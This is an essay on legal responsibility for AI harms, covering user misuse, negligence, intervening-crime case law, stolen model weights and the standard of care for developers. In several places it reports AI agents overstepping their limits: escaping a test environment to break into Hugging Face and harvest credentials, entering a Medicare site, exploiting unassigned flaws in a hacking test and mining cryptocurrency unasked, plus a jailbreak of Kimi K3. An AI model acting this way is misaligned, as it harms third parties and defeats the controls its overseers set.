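A lawyer who files invented citations is responsible for a different reason. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did not intend to deceive the court when they asked ChatGPT for cases, so the first two premises fail. The judge still imposed a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. That duty existed long before ChatGPT, and a lawyer who filed a careless trainee's work without checking it would also have broken it.

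The lawyer's case therefore doesn't apply to everyone who believes a chatbot. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers, but object to the general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, and add that companies design these systems to sound confident.

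### When the user is the victim

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI. They claimed that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI replied in November that, if anything could be called a cause of his death, it was at least partly his own "misuse" of ChatGPT. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also described his use as unauthorised, unintended, "unforeseeable" or improper.

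The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers also said ChatGPT had pointed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its warnings. The family makes a claim about design, blaming the company for releasing the model despite concerns about its safety.

Raine may have broken OpenAI's rules, but this kind of "misuse" is very different from exploiting a tool to hurt somebody else. It makes little sense to say that a suicidal boy "knew it was wrong" as a fraudster does. The usual reasons for holding a user responsible are also missing, because nobody can deter him or make him pay damages. Blaming him can only reduce or remove what OpenAI owes his parents.

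Californian law recognises misuse as a defence in product cases. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer escapes liability completely only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce an award. "Unforeseeable" is therefore the most important word in OpenAI's list and the hardest to defend. The 100 referrals show that OpenAI had tried to protect people in Raine's position, but also that it expected such people to use ChatGPT.

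The plea has not discouraged other plaintiffs. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI again argues that it could not have foreseen the harm, because it could not have known what the gunman planned. It also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

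A crisis does not always excuse a user who threatens other people. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had answered "I'm impressed". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. Chail still received a nine-year sentence, which he began in a secure hospital.

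### When a harmless request goes wrong

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find it running a pyramid scheme, with hired staff and weekly meetings. The user chose a lawful goal and knew of nothing wrong, so the tool argument gives no reason to blame them. They have probably committed no crime either, so negligence is the remaining basis for holding them responsible.

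Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have expected. A user who tells an agent to send an email can expect it to write some text and send it, so the user might be liable if the text is defamatory. Negligence is a poor fit for a user who asks an agent to make money and gets a pyramid scheme, because hardly anyone would expect that. Even developers are sometimes surprised by what their agents do. An agent that researchers at Alibaba were training began mining cryptocurrency, though none of their prompts had asked for it.

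Closer supervision is of limited help. An agent is of little use if the user has to approve each of several hundred steps. A user who approves only the important steps may fail to recognise one, because an ordinary-looking email can contain a company's secrets.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects surprise to become a weaker excuse for users as the risks become common knowledge. A court could then ask what access the user gave the agent before it started, such as a bank card with no spending limit or every password in an inbox. Users can understand and control those choices.

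Holding users responsible would be fair to someone who ignored a clear warning. It would be harder on a baker who accepted the product's default settings, because the developer chose those settings and knew far more about the danger. Businesses may face a stricter test than private users, since courts can compare their conduct with normal practice in their industry.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would go further and make users strictly liable for commonly known risks. It borrows from Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal may have to pay even if they were not careless. But a user who ignores such a risk is usually negligent already, so the new rule would mainly affect people who knew the risk, took sensible precautions and were unlucky. It would not help the first victims of a new kind of failure, because the paper concedes that a user who had no way to know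 of a danger might still escape liability.

### Lending a machine one's own freedom

The philosophy paper *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) proposes holding users responsible regardless of what they foresaw. It starts from the right forfeiture theory of punishment, which holds that people have a right to act without interference only if they respect the same right in others. Under this theory, a thief breaks that condition and forfeits some freedom, which is why the state may lock him up.

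A machine cannot respect anyone's rights or take the blame for violating them, so it has no right to act freely. People who set an autonomous machine to work lend it their own freedom but keep the duties that come with that freedom, so they cannot later disown what the machine does. The baker whose agent took money from a customer's bank account would have to compensate the customer, even if no reasonable person could have foreseen it.

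Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke liken this responsibility to responsibility for an accident, so the baker would not deserve the blame that a thief does. They hold the user responsible only if the manufacturer was not careless and gave the user enough information to decide whether to use the machine. The user may be a company or a state, as when an army sends out an autonomous weapon.

Their proposal would make the user pay, but one of their examples does not support that. In it, a passer-by helps an old man load a sofa into his car and then learns that the man was stealing it. They think the helper is responsible in a restricted sense. Most people would expect the helper to feel bad and to tell the police what happened, but few would expect the helper to pay for the sofa.

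The case for holding users responsible is more convincing when the user profits from the machine. If a delivery company sends out a thousand robots and one of them injures a pedestrian, it seems unfair to leave the pedestrian with the cost while the company keeps the earnings. This argument is weaker for a private person who uses an AI agent once to book a holiday.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also claim that their rule would create good incentives. Users would take more care and choose safer machines, so manufacturers would have to compete on safety. This could work for an army or a hospital, which can test a product before buying it. But the baker cannot know which agent is least likely to break into a bank, and would probably choose on price. Many private users also could not afford to compensate a victim, which gives them less reason to be careful.

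### Whether blaming users protects the makers

Maitra and colleagues object that talk of responsible users draws attention away from the companies that decide how AI products work. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the US Senate that the company wants to give adults "a lot of freedom" and to trust them to be responsible. Companion apps remind users that the chatbot isn't a real person, and Maitra and colleagues ask why products misleading enough to need that warning are freely available to teenagers. They compare the focus on users with climate policy, where research suggests that arguments about personal habits crowd out arguments about laws because public attention is limited.

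The direct reply is that blaming a user does not rule out blaming others. Maitra and colleagues themselves say that they do not want to excuse individual misuse. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke answer a similar objection, that holding users responsible will make manufacturers careless, by noting that a careless manufacturer remains responsible under their rule.

That reply works only if someone can prove the carelessness, and the company usually holds the evidence. A victim who already has a named user to sue may never look for it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's rule would therefore protect manufacturers more in practice than in theory, unless courts or regulators could make them hand over their test results.

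The Grok affair gives little support to the fear that blaming users will draw attention away from companies. Musk blamed users in the first days of January 2026. Chan reports that, within the same week, India told X to act against offending users and to review how Grok worked, while Malaysia's regulator said it was investigating users and would summon a company representative. However, the Grok images were public and shocking, and many of the victims knew what had happened to them. Companies are more likely to escape attention when the harm is less visible, such as when an AI gives a wrong answer with a note telling the user to check it.

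## The store-theft analogy

A shopkeeper goes home without locking the door, and a thief empties the shelves overnight. The thief is guilty, but some people will also blame the shopkeeper for leaving the door unlocked. In debates about AI, people often use this comparison to ask whether a company whose product is easy to misuse shares the blame for the misuse.

Who is responsible under the analogy depends partly on who the shopkeeper is. Critics of AI companies usually treat the company as the shopkeeper and the misuser as the thief. In the Grok affair, that makes xAI the careless shopkeeper and the people who ordered sexualised images the thieves. When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers, the organisation may look like the shop, and people ask why its security was so weak. Others see the agent as the thief and the AI company as its employer.

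Lawyers discuss such cases in terms of intervening acts, which are later choices by someone else, such as crimes, that come between a careless act and the harm. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, observes that first-year law students usually doubt that a merely careless person should ever pay for another person's crime. Courts often share that doubt, but they have made exceptions, and small changes to the shop story can decide whether one applies.

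### A shop that loses its own goods

In the basic story, the shop loses only its own stock. The unlocked door does not excuse the thief, because the owner made the goods easier to take but did not give them away. If carelessness cancelled an owner's rights, people who forgot their keys would lose the law's protection when they needed it. English law applies the same reasoning to compensation. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, someone who deliberately takes another person's goods cannot have the damages reduced because the owner was careless.

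The shopkeeper was still foolish to leave the door open, and may have to explain it to a business partner or an insurer. But being foolish with one's own property is different from wronging somebody else, and criticising the shopkeeper does not make the thief any less guilty.

The same is true of a hacked organisation. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* recounts how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a dataset that made its servers run code. They then collected login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. If Hugging Face had poor security, it may owe an explanation to customers who trusted it with their data, but that would not excuse OpenAI.

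However, the rule that protects careless owners applies when someone takes their property deliberately, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to break in. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face had also been careless and ask the court to reduce the award, a partial defence that a burglar lacks.

OpenAI would be in an awkward position if it blamed Hugging Face for failing to stop the agents, because it had failed to contain them itself. The agents reached Hugging Face only after escaping from OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

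### A checkout built for speed

Some shops make theft easier on purpose, or at least knowingly. Adrian Beck and Matt Hopkins, criminologists at the University of Leicester, studied shops where customers scan their own goods as they walk around. In audits of about a million shopping trips, unscanned goods made up nearly 4% of the total value. Some of these were honest mistakes, so a thief who is caught can claim to have made one too. In *Scan and Rob!* (2017), Beck and Hopkins argued that retailers have a social responsibility not to create opportunities for crime in pursuit of sales.

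The customer who slips a steak past the scanner is still a thief. But unlike a shopkeeper who forgot to lock up, the retailer chose to install self-checkouts after comparing the savings on wages with the likely losses from theft. That decision also affects police officers, who have to deal with the thefts, and a teenager may get a criminal record for something he would never have tried in front of a cashier.

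An AI company can tempt people in a similar way. Grok let people make fake nude photographs by typing a sentence, when they would once have needed editing skills or help from a friend, who might have objected.

Making a store convenient is not wrong in itself, though. Supermarkets' open shelves make theft easier than when grocers kept everything behind the counter, but few people want to return to that arrangement. To blame the retailer, a critic needs to show that the store could have reduced the temptation without losing much of what honest customers value.

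### A decorator who forgot the lock

The analogy becomes more useful when one person leaves the door open and another loses the goods. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief came in and stole valuables. The householder sued the decorator and won.

The decorator's lawyer relied on an earlier judge's remark that a stranger who deliberately does harm becomes "a new and independent cause". Lord Justice Tucker replied that the decorator had been careless precisely because he failed to guard against thieves. It would be odd if a thief's entry excused someone whose duty was to keep thieves out.

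The decorator's liability did not make the thief any less responsible. Lord Hoffmann later used the case to explain that the answer to a question about causes can depend on why a court is asking it. At the thief's trial, the cause of the loss was the thief's choice, while in the claim against the decorator it was the unlocked door.

Lord Hoffmann was deciding a pollution case in the House of Lords, *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). A company kept diesel in a tank with no lock on its tap, and had attached a pipe that bypassed the barrier meant to contain spills. Somebody, possibly a stranger with a grudge, opened the tap and the diesel ran into a river. The judges upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, even though whoever opened the tap had caused it too. But they were interpreting a statute meant to keep rivers clean, and the House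 of Lords later said that the decision did not set general rules about causation.

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and academics. Two of its sections deal with intervening crimes, and the Michigan Supreme Court's *Johnston v. Harris* (1972) sets out both.

- **Section 448** starts from the ordinary rule that a deliberate crime relieves an earlier careless person of liability, even if the carelessness gave the criminal an opportunity. The rule does not apply if the careless person should have realised that such an opportunity was likely to arise and that someone might take it.
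- **Section 449** covers conduct that is careless because someone may respond to it in a particular way. If someone does respond in that way, the careless person can still be liable, even if the response is a crime.

In the Michigan case, a robber in the dark, unlocked entrance of a Detroit apartment building attacked an elderly tenant. The lower courts thought the landlord's failure to provide a lock and proper lighting was not a proximate cause of the attack. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, because the danger of leaving an entrance dark and unlocked in a high-crime area is that a criminal may wait there.

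A victim can rely on the two sections only if the careless person owed them a duty of care. The decorator owed one under his contract with the householder, and a landlord's relationship with a tenant can create one. In *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), England's Court of Appeal considered a claim between parties who had no contract. An architect borrowed the keys to an empty cinema in Leeds, switched off the alarm and spent about an hour inspecting the building. The owner claimed about £6.5 million from the architect's firm, alleging that he had left a side door unlocked and that an intruder had got in and later started a fire.

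A lower court had thrown the claim out, but the Court of Appeal allowed it to continue, without deciding whether the architect had been negligent. Lord Justice Coulson pointed out that courts readily find liability when someone working on or visiting another person's property leaves it insecure. They are much more reluctant to hold the owner of an empty building liable when the owner has done nothing and intruders use the building to damage the neighbours' property.

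The leading example of that reluctance is the House of Lords' decision in *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd; Maloco v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), which also involved an empty cinema. Vandals set it on fire, and the blaze damaged a café and a church. The owner did not have to pay because it had not known that young people were breaking in, the building contained nothing inherently dangerous, and probably only a 24-hour guard would have prevented the fire.

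A developer that releases a model is actively putting something into the world, so it cannot plausibly compare itself to the owner of an empty cinema. It is not much like the decorator either. The householder had let the decorator in and trusted him with the house, whereas a pensioner who loses her savings to a chatbot-written scam may never have dealt with the chatbot's developer.

### Keys left in the ignition

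Stolen-vehicle cases are closer to AI misuse because the careless owner and the injured person are usually strangers. American courts have disagreed about these cases.

In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley in Washington with the key in the ignition, expecting a garage attendant to put it away for the night. Within two hours an unknown person drove off in it and ran over the plaintiff. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held the truck's owner liable, even though the thief's conduct was probably criminal.

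A local rule requiring drivers to lock unattended vehicles was central to the decision. The judges thought it was meant to protect people in the street. A thief can do far more damage with an unlocked truck than with an unlocked bicycle, even though the truck is not much more likely to attract one. On this reasoning, the danger of the stolen object matters more than how easy it is to steal.

Eleven years later, the Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Mary Stanley had left her key in her parked car in San Francisco, and a thief drove off and hit a motorcyclist. San Francisco also had a rule about locking cars, but by its terms it had no bearing on civil lawsuits, so the motorcyclist could not rely on it and lost.

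Justice Roger Traynor accepted that Stanley had been careless with her own property, but denied that she owed the motorcyclist a duty to protect him from a thief's bad driving. He compared her with someone who lends a car to a friend. The lender knows that the friend will drive it and might crash, but is not negligent unless there is reason to think the friend is an incompetent driver. Stanley had created only a risk that someone would drive her car, so it would be strange to treat her more harshly than a willing lender.

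The two decisions differ less than their results suggest. Traynor acknowledged that a suitable statute could create the kind of duty the Washington judges had found. And ten years later, the Supreme Court of California allowed a father and son to recover damages after a thief crashed a stolen truck into them. The owner's employees had left the partly loaded truck unlocked overnight, with the keys inside, in an area known for heavy drinking. The type of vehicle and where it was left made a crash much more likely than in Stanley's case.

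Even where there is a suitable rule, liability has limits. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, a thief took a truck from a lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later, south of Petersburg, Virginia. The truck's owner was not liable because the crash was too remote from the careless parking.

English law is less generous to victims in such cases. In *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993), a driver had left a minibus unlocked outside a pub with the key in the ignition, and the relief driver never turned up. About nine hours after the first driver left, someone stole the bus and killed Jacqueline Topp, who was cycling home from work. The Court of Appeal held that the bus company owed her no duty of care. Coulson later suggested that nobody could have foreseen the thief driving so badly. This is hard to believe, since someone who steals a bus late at night is likely to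 drive carelessly.

Traynor's comparison with lending matters for AI because most people who misuse it are customers. A car owner is not careless just for lending a car to an ordinary adult, and by the same reasoning an AI company is not careless just for selling a subscription to one. But courts in both countries recognise that lending to someone who is visibly drunk can be negligent.

An AI company may also learn more about a customer than a car owner can about a borrower. The owner usually does not see where the car goes, while a chatbot company receives every message and can refuse the next request or close the account. If its systems have already flagged a user for planning a fraud, continuing to help that user looks much more like lending a car to a drunk driver. But the company can learn this only by examining what customers write, and many customers would object to that.

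### A gun shop and its stolen stock

If a gun shop is left unlocked, thieves can steal weapons that could be used to kill strangers. In July 1993 thieves stole several handguns from On Target, a shop in Maryland. Two months later an unknown person used one of them to murder Joanne Valentine outside her home. Her husband sued the shop for failing to protect its stock.

Maryland's highest court rejected the claim. Judge Karwacki wrote that a shop could not owe a duty to the world at large to protect it from criminals. He thought such a duty would burden shopkeepers heavily and bring the public "only a hypothetical benefit at best". The husband's complaint was also weak because it did not describe how the shop had displayed the guns or could have prevented the theft.

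The remark about a hypothetical benefit is unconvincing. A locked cabinet will not stop every thief, but people who steal guns are more likely than most buyers to use them in crimes or sell them to criminals. *Valentine v. On Target, Inc*, an article about the case, argued that public policy required gun dealers to take reasonable care.

Karwacki left room for a better claim. He quoted a leading textbook on tort law, which says that people may have to take precautions if they create "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". He also distinguished an Ohio case in which minors stole a gun from a gun show and shot people with it. The organisers knew about thefts at earlier shows but let unsupervised minors in, and one dealer had sold ammunition to a minor. An appeal court decided that the victims' claim should go to trial.

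The Ohio claim was stronger because the organisers knew about earlier thefts. Likewise, the case against an AI company is stronger if it has received hundreds of reports of the same abuse and changed nothing than if a new kind of misuse surprised it, even if the product is dangerous in both cases.

Legislatures can settle the question of duty directly. Since 2022, New Jersey has allowed its attorney general to sue gun businesses that fail to take reasonable precautions against theft. The attorney general used that power against a gun shop in the *FSS Armory Complaint* (2023). The state did not have to show that the shop owed a common-law duty to each person a stolen gun might hurt. A 2005 federal law, by contrast, protects gun sellers from most civil claims over criminal misuse. A court therefore cannot use a comparison with gun shops to determine which approach a legislature would want for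 AI.

### A robot that robs a bank

Voss's example of the money-making bot that robs a bank changes the story more than the others because it has no human thief. The law of intervening acts gives special weight to a later crime because a person freely chose to commit it. Under current law, software cannot make that kind of choice, so its owner cannot blame it as the real wrongdoer the way the decorator blamed the burglar.

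The owner is more like someone whose guard dog gets loose and bites the postman, since the bite would not count as a separate crime by somebody else. Comparing the agent to a dishonest employee fails because, as Weil noted, a model is not legally an employee.

Voss also discusses a defence of OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face case, where the company had deliberately weakened the agents' safeguards to test their hacking abilities. Its defenders compare this to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which does not make the crash a crime. The comparison is fair with respect to criminal intent, but engineers who remove the brakes have an especially strong reason to make sure the car cannot leave the test track.

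OpenAI also had some warning. In May 2026 researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, published a paper on the same hacking test. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had captured 210 targets, but that only 120 counted because the model had reached the other 90 through flaws it was not assigned to exploit. The results made it harder to assume that the agents would use only the methods they were assigned, although breaking into another company is a much larger step than using the wrong flaw inside a test.

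### Where an AI company differs from a shop

If a shop is robbed because its owner was careless, the owner bears the loss. Owners therefore have a reason to buy a lock even if no law requires one, and after a burglary they will probably buy a better one. An AI company may lose very little when a customer uses its model to defraud a pensioner, and it keeps the customer's subscription fee. The comparison with a shop understates the case for holding the AI company legally responsible, because the company lacks the shopkeeper's main reason to be careful.

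The word "thief" also suggests an intruder, whereas someone who misuses an AI system is usually a paying customer. This weakens an AI company's claim that it could not have known who was using its system, but it does not make every customer's crime the company's fault, for the reason Traynor gave about lending a car.

Some customers do get around the safeguards, as xAI says Terry Harwood did with Grok. Such a customer is more like a buyer who shows a gun shop a forged licence. The shop has a strong defence if the forgery was good, but a weak one if it had accepted the same crude forgery a thousand times.

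Scale makes a bigger difference. A village shop that leaves its door open for one night will probably not be robbed. If an AI service has 200 million users and only one in 100,000 is a fraudster, it has 2,000 fraudsters. The company can be practically certain that some of its users are fraudsters, even though it does not know which ones.

This matters because judges often ask how likely the crime was. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), the Court of Appeal discussed a test proposed by Lord Reid, under which the first careless party remains liable only if the later act was "very likely to happen". A council's sewer works had damaged a house, and squatters broke in while it stood empty. The council accepted responsibility for the subsidence but did not have to pay for the squatters' damage and thefts, which came to nearly £30,000. Under Lord Reid's test, an AI company's liability might depend on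 whether a court considered the likelihood of a crime by one customer or by any of its customers.

Considering all of a company's customers together would make almost every large business seem careless. A car-rental company with a million customers can be sure that a few will use its cars in robberies, and nobody thinks it should close. A company that is nearly certain of such harm can't claim to be surprised by it, but a victim still has to show that the company should have done more. That depends on how the burden of a precaution compares with the harm it would prevent.

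Scale can also make precautions cheaper. In the Dunfermline cinema case, Lord Griffiths worried about requiring round-the-clock guards at tens of thousands of empty buildings, whereas an AI company can often fix a weak safeguard once for every customer. But AI safeguards can hinder legitimate users in a way that a shop's lock, which is open during business hours, does not. A filter that stops poisoners may also frustrate nurses and crime novelists.

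### Stolen model weights

One kind of AI case involves actual theft, when someone copies a model's weights without permission. The weights are the numbers the model acquired during training, and with them the thief can run the model without its developer and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The developer still has its own copy, but cannot get the stolen one back or switch it off.

Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta had given out the copies itself, so the leak was more like a library member passing on a restricted book than like a burglary.

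A developer whose weights are stolen loses something valuable, so it has the same reason as any shopkeeper to pay for good security. It may still spend too little, because it will consider the loss to its own business but not the harm the thief later does to strangers. In this respect, the developer is again more like a gun shop than an ordinary store.

Suing the developer would be difficult. Suppose criminals steal the weights through a badly protected account and use the model six months later to attack a hospital. A judge who followed the Maryland decision might say that the developer owed no duty to such a wide group of possible victims. The hospital would also have to prove that the attack would not have happened without the stolen model. If the criminals could have done the same with a model that anyone can download, the claim would fail on factual cause.

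Better security might not have stopped the theft, either. In a case about burglars who broke through the wall of an empty building into the storeroom next door, Lord Justice Oliver doubted that even a good lock would have stopped a determined gang. Foreign intelligence services are more capable than most gangs. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described 38 ways to attack a developer's defences, and concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible. A developer robbed by such a service has a good answer to a negligence claim, unlike one robbed through a former employee's password that it forgot to cancel.

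A statute could change the legal position, as Washington's rule about locking vehicles did. California's SB 53, in force since 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they protect unreleased weights. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties it creates, so a hospital could not count on using the law in its own claim.

### The version that supports shared blame

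The store-theft analogy gives little support to the idea of shared blame. A shop owner whose goods are stolen can be foolish without having wronged anybody. That helps defend an organisation that was hacked, but it hardly applies to a company whose product hurts other people. The analogy also doesn't excuse someone who misuses AI, since the thief has no excuse.

The best comparison for AI misuse is a gun dealer who knows that customers are using its goods to commit crimes in a particular way, could make this much harder at a reasonable cost, and changes nothing. The dealer and the criminals are then both to blame, for different things. A court might find that the dealer had no duty to the victim, as in Maryland, but the dealer would still be morally to blame.

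When an agent breaks in without instructions, "shared blame" is misleading, because the agent bears no blame. A developer that knew its agents tended to get around barriers, and gave them an easy way out, cannot shift part of its responsibility to them by calling them thieves.

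## What reasonable care requires of a developer

Negligence law would require a gun dealer to fit a better lock for a few hundred dollars, but not to post an armed guard at every window, which would put the shop out of business. Most victims of an AI developer will probably have to rely on negligence law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that courts are unlikely under current law to make AI companies pay regardless of fault, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry is still working out what good practice is. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

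Legal scholars have mostly opposed using negligence law for AI, though much of their work predates today's general-purpose models. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends its use with some qualifications. The article focuses on foundation models, which learn from an enormous range of data and can do many unrelated jobs, such as drafting a will or reconfiguring a company's servers. A rule designed for self-driving cars would suit these models badly, whereas negligence covers careless conduct of almost any kind.

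Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer. If a model helps small clinics read scans, the developer receives only its fees, but a court deciding whether the release was reasonable can also consider the benefit to patients.

### Weighing a safeguard against the risk

The best-known statement of this balance is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant, who could have raised the alarm in time to save it, had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of taking precautions (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this formula, an owner is careless if B is less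 than P × L. Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

Read literally, the formula treats a precaution as if it removed the whole risk, which few precautions do. The marginal version compares the cost of one more precaution with the expected loss that it would prevent:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and a safeguard would cost $2 million a year. If the safeguard cuts the chance to 0.4%, it reduces the expected loss by $3 million a year (0.6% of $500 million). That is more than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If it cuts the chance only to 0.8%, it reduces the expected loss by $1 million, and leaving it out is not negligent. The literal formula would wrongly make the developer negligent in the 0.8% case, because it compares the $2 million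 cost with the full expected loss of $5 million.

The cost of a safeguard includes the value of the legitimate work it blocks, as well as the engineers' wages. Suppose the version that cuts the chance to 0.4% also blocks work worth $1.5 million a year to customers. Its total cost is then $3.5 million, more than it saves. Developers will be tempted to exaggerate these losses, since only they have detailed records of what their customers do.

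Juries rarely do this calculation. They are usually told only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. In an AI case the calculation would be rough anyway, because a 1% yearly chance means about one disaster a century, and no AI company has records going back that far. The developer must estimate the risk from tests and near misses, but the jury considers that estimate after a disaster, when 1% looks far too low. The formula is useful mainly because it keeps the argument on specific things the company should have done, rather than on a general complaint that it "should have been safer."

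Even a careful developer leaves other people exposed to some risk. In the example, the better safeguard still leaves an expected loss of $2 million a year. If removing the remaining risk would cost $3 million, reasonable care does not require it, and the victims of a disaster receive nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for rogue agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to outsiders. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that remaining loss.

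### From training to internal use

Ramakrishnan divides the life of a foundation model into training the baseline model, enhancing its capabilities, releasing it and using it inside the company. The developer's knowledge and control change from stage to stage, and so does what a court could reasonably expect of the developer.

During initial training, the model learns from its data and nobody outside the company can use it. The developer can leave out some dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for growing pathogens, and can protect the model from theft. But the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do. Someone hurt years later would also struggle to connect the injury to one decision about training data, so a claim based on this stage alone will rarely succeed.

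The developer then makes the model more capable, perhaps by training it on specialised material, rewarding it for completing tasks and connecting it to a web browser. Rewards can cause foreseeable problems. If an exercise rewards an agent for fetching a file, an agent that breaks into a server to get it may be rewarded as much as one that asks for permission. A careful developer would look for such behaviour and stop rewarding it. It would also retest the model after adding a capability, because testing a model as a chatbot reveals little about what it will do with a bank login.

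A developer should act on bad test results. In a hacking test published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 often exploited flaws it was not assigned, which gave OpenAI good reason to check whether its later models would respect limits outside a test.

At release, the developer decides how much control to keep over the model. In a closed release, the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse, fix weak safeguards and cut off users. In an open release, anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes how the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous material on terrorist plots, assassinations and biological weapons. The developer of a closed model could try to fix that weakness for every user at once, but the developer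 of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies, so it needs to test more thoroughly before release.

That does not make every open release careless. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. If the companies are right, a court deciding whether a developer should have kept a model closed should consider the benefits that would have been lost. Some developers can postpone the choice by first giving the model to a limited group and watching what happens.

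A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI was using its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities outside the scope of products liability, which deals mainly with things that companies sell, but negligence law can still apply to internal use.

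Carelessness may be easiest to prove at this stage, because the company chooses the task, the network access and the monitoring, and can restrict the model without hurting paying customers. OpenAI acknowledged that the model in the Medicare case lacked the safeguards on its public products. A company can hardly argue that a safeguard it already has is too expensive to develop. It may have a fair reason to switch some safeguards off when they would spoil a test of how well a model can hack, but the Medicare agent was researching health spending.

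### What a court can measure a developer against

AI developers accused of negligence have little established practice to cite in their defense, unlike surgeons, who have decades of it. A court will therefore have to piece together a standard of care from other evidence.

Assessing reasonable care usually starts with industry custom. If every major competitor requires a person's approval before an agent spends money, a developer that does not will need to explain why. But custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug companies supplied them. Hand, who also decided this case, held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device. This matters for AI because a handful of companies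 dominate the field and are racing one another. If they all skip the same test, a defence based on custom would let them set their own legal standard.

AI companies have begun to write down some of their standards. In late September 2026, AI executives signed a commitment with the White House that describes "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives victims no right to sue if a company breaks it. A victim's lawyer could still offer the document as evidence of what the industry considers proper.

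A developer's own safety framework is more specific. Large developers publish these frameworks to explain which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. If a company promises in its framework that no agent will use a password without permission, and then releases an agent that does, the promise suggests that the precaution was possible and worth taking. American courts generally accept internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, since otherwise a company with strict rules could lose a case that a company with no rules would win.

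Public warnings can also be used as evidence against the company that issues them. A notice that an agent "may take unexpected actions" warns the user, but it also shows that the developer knew about the problem. It does not protect a stranger whose account the agent enters, since the stranger never saw it.

A company's own documents can be used to show what it knew, so a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not looking. Ramakrishnan calls liability after the event "in certain respects perverse" for this reason. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, yet the prospect of being sued discourages them from investigating and reporting what they find. 葉 reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that no law requires AI companies to disclose when hackers break into their most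 advanced models or hostile groups use them.

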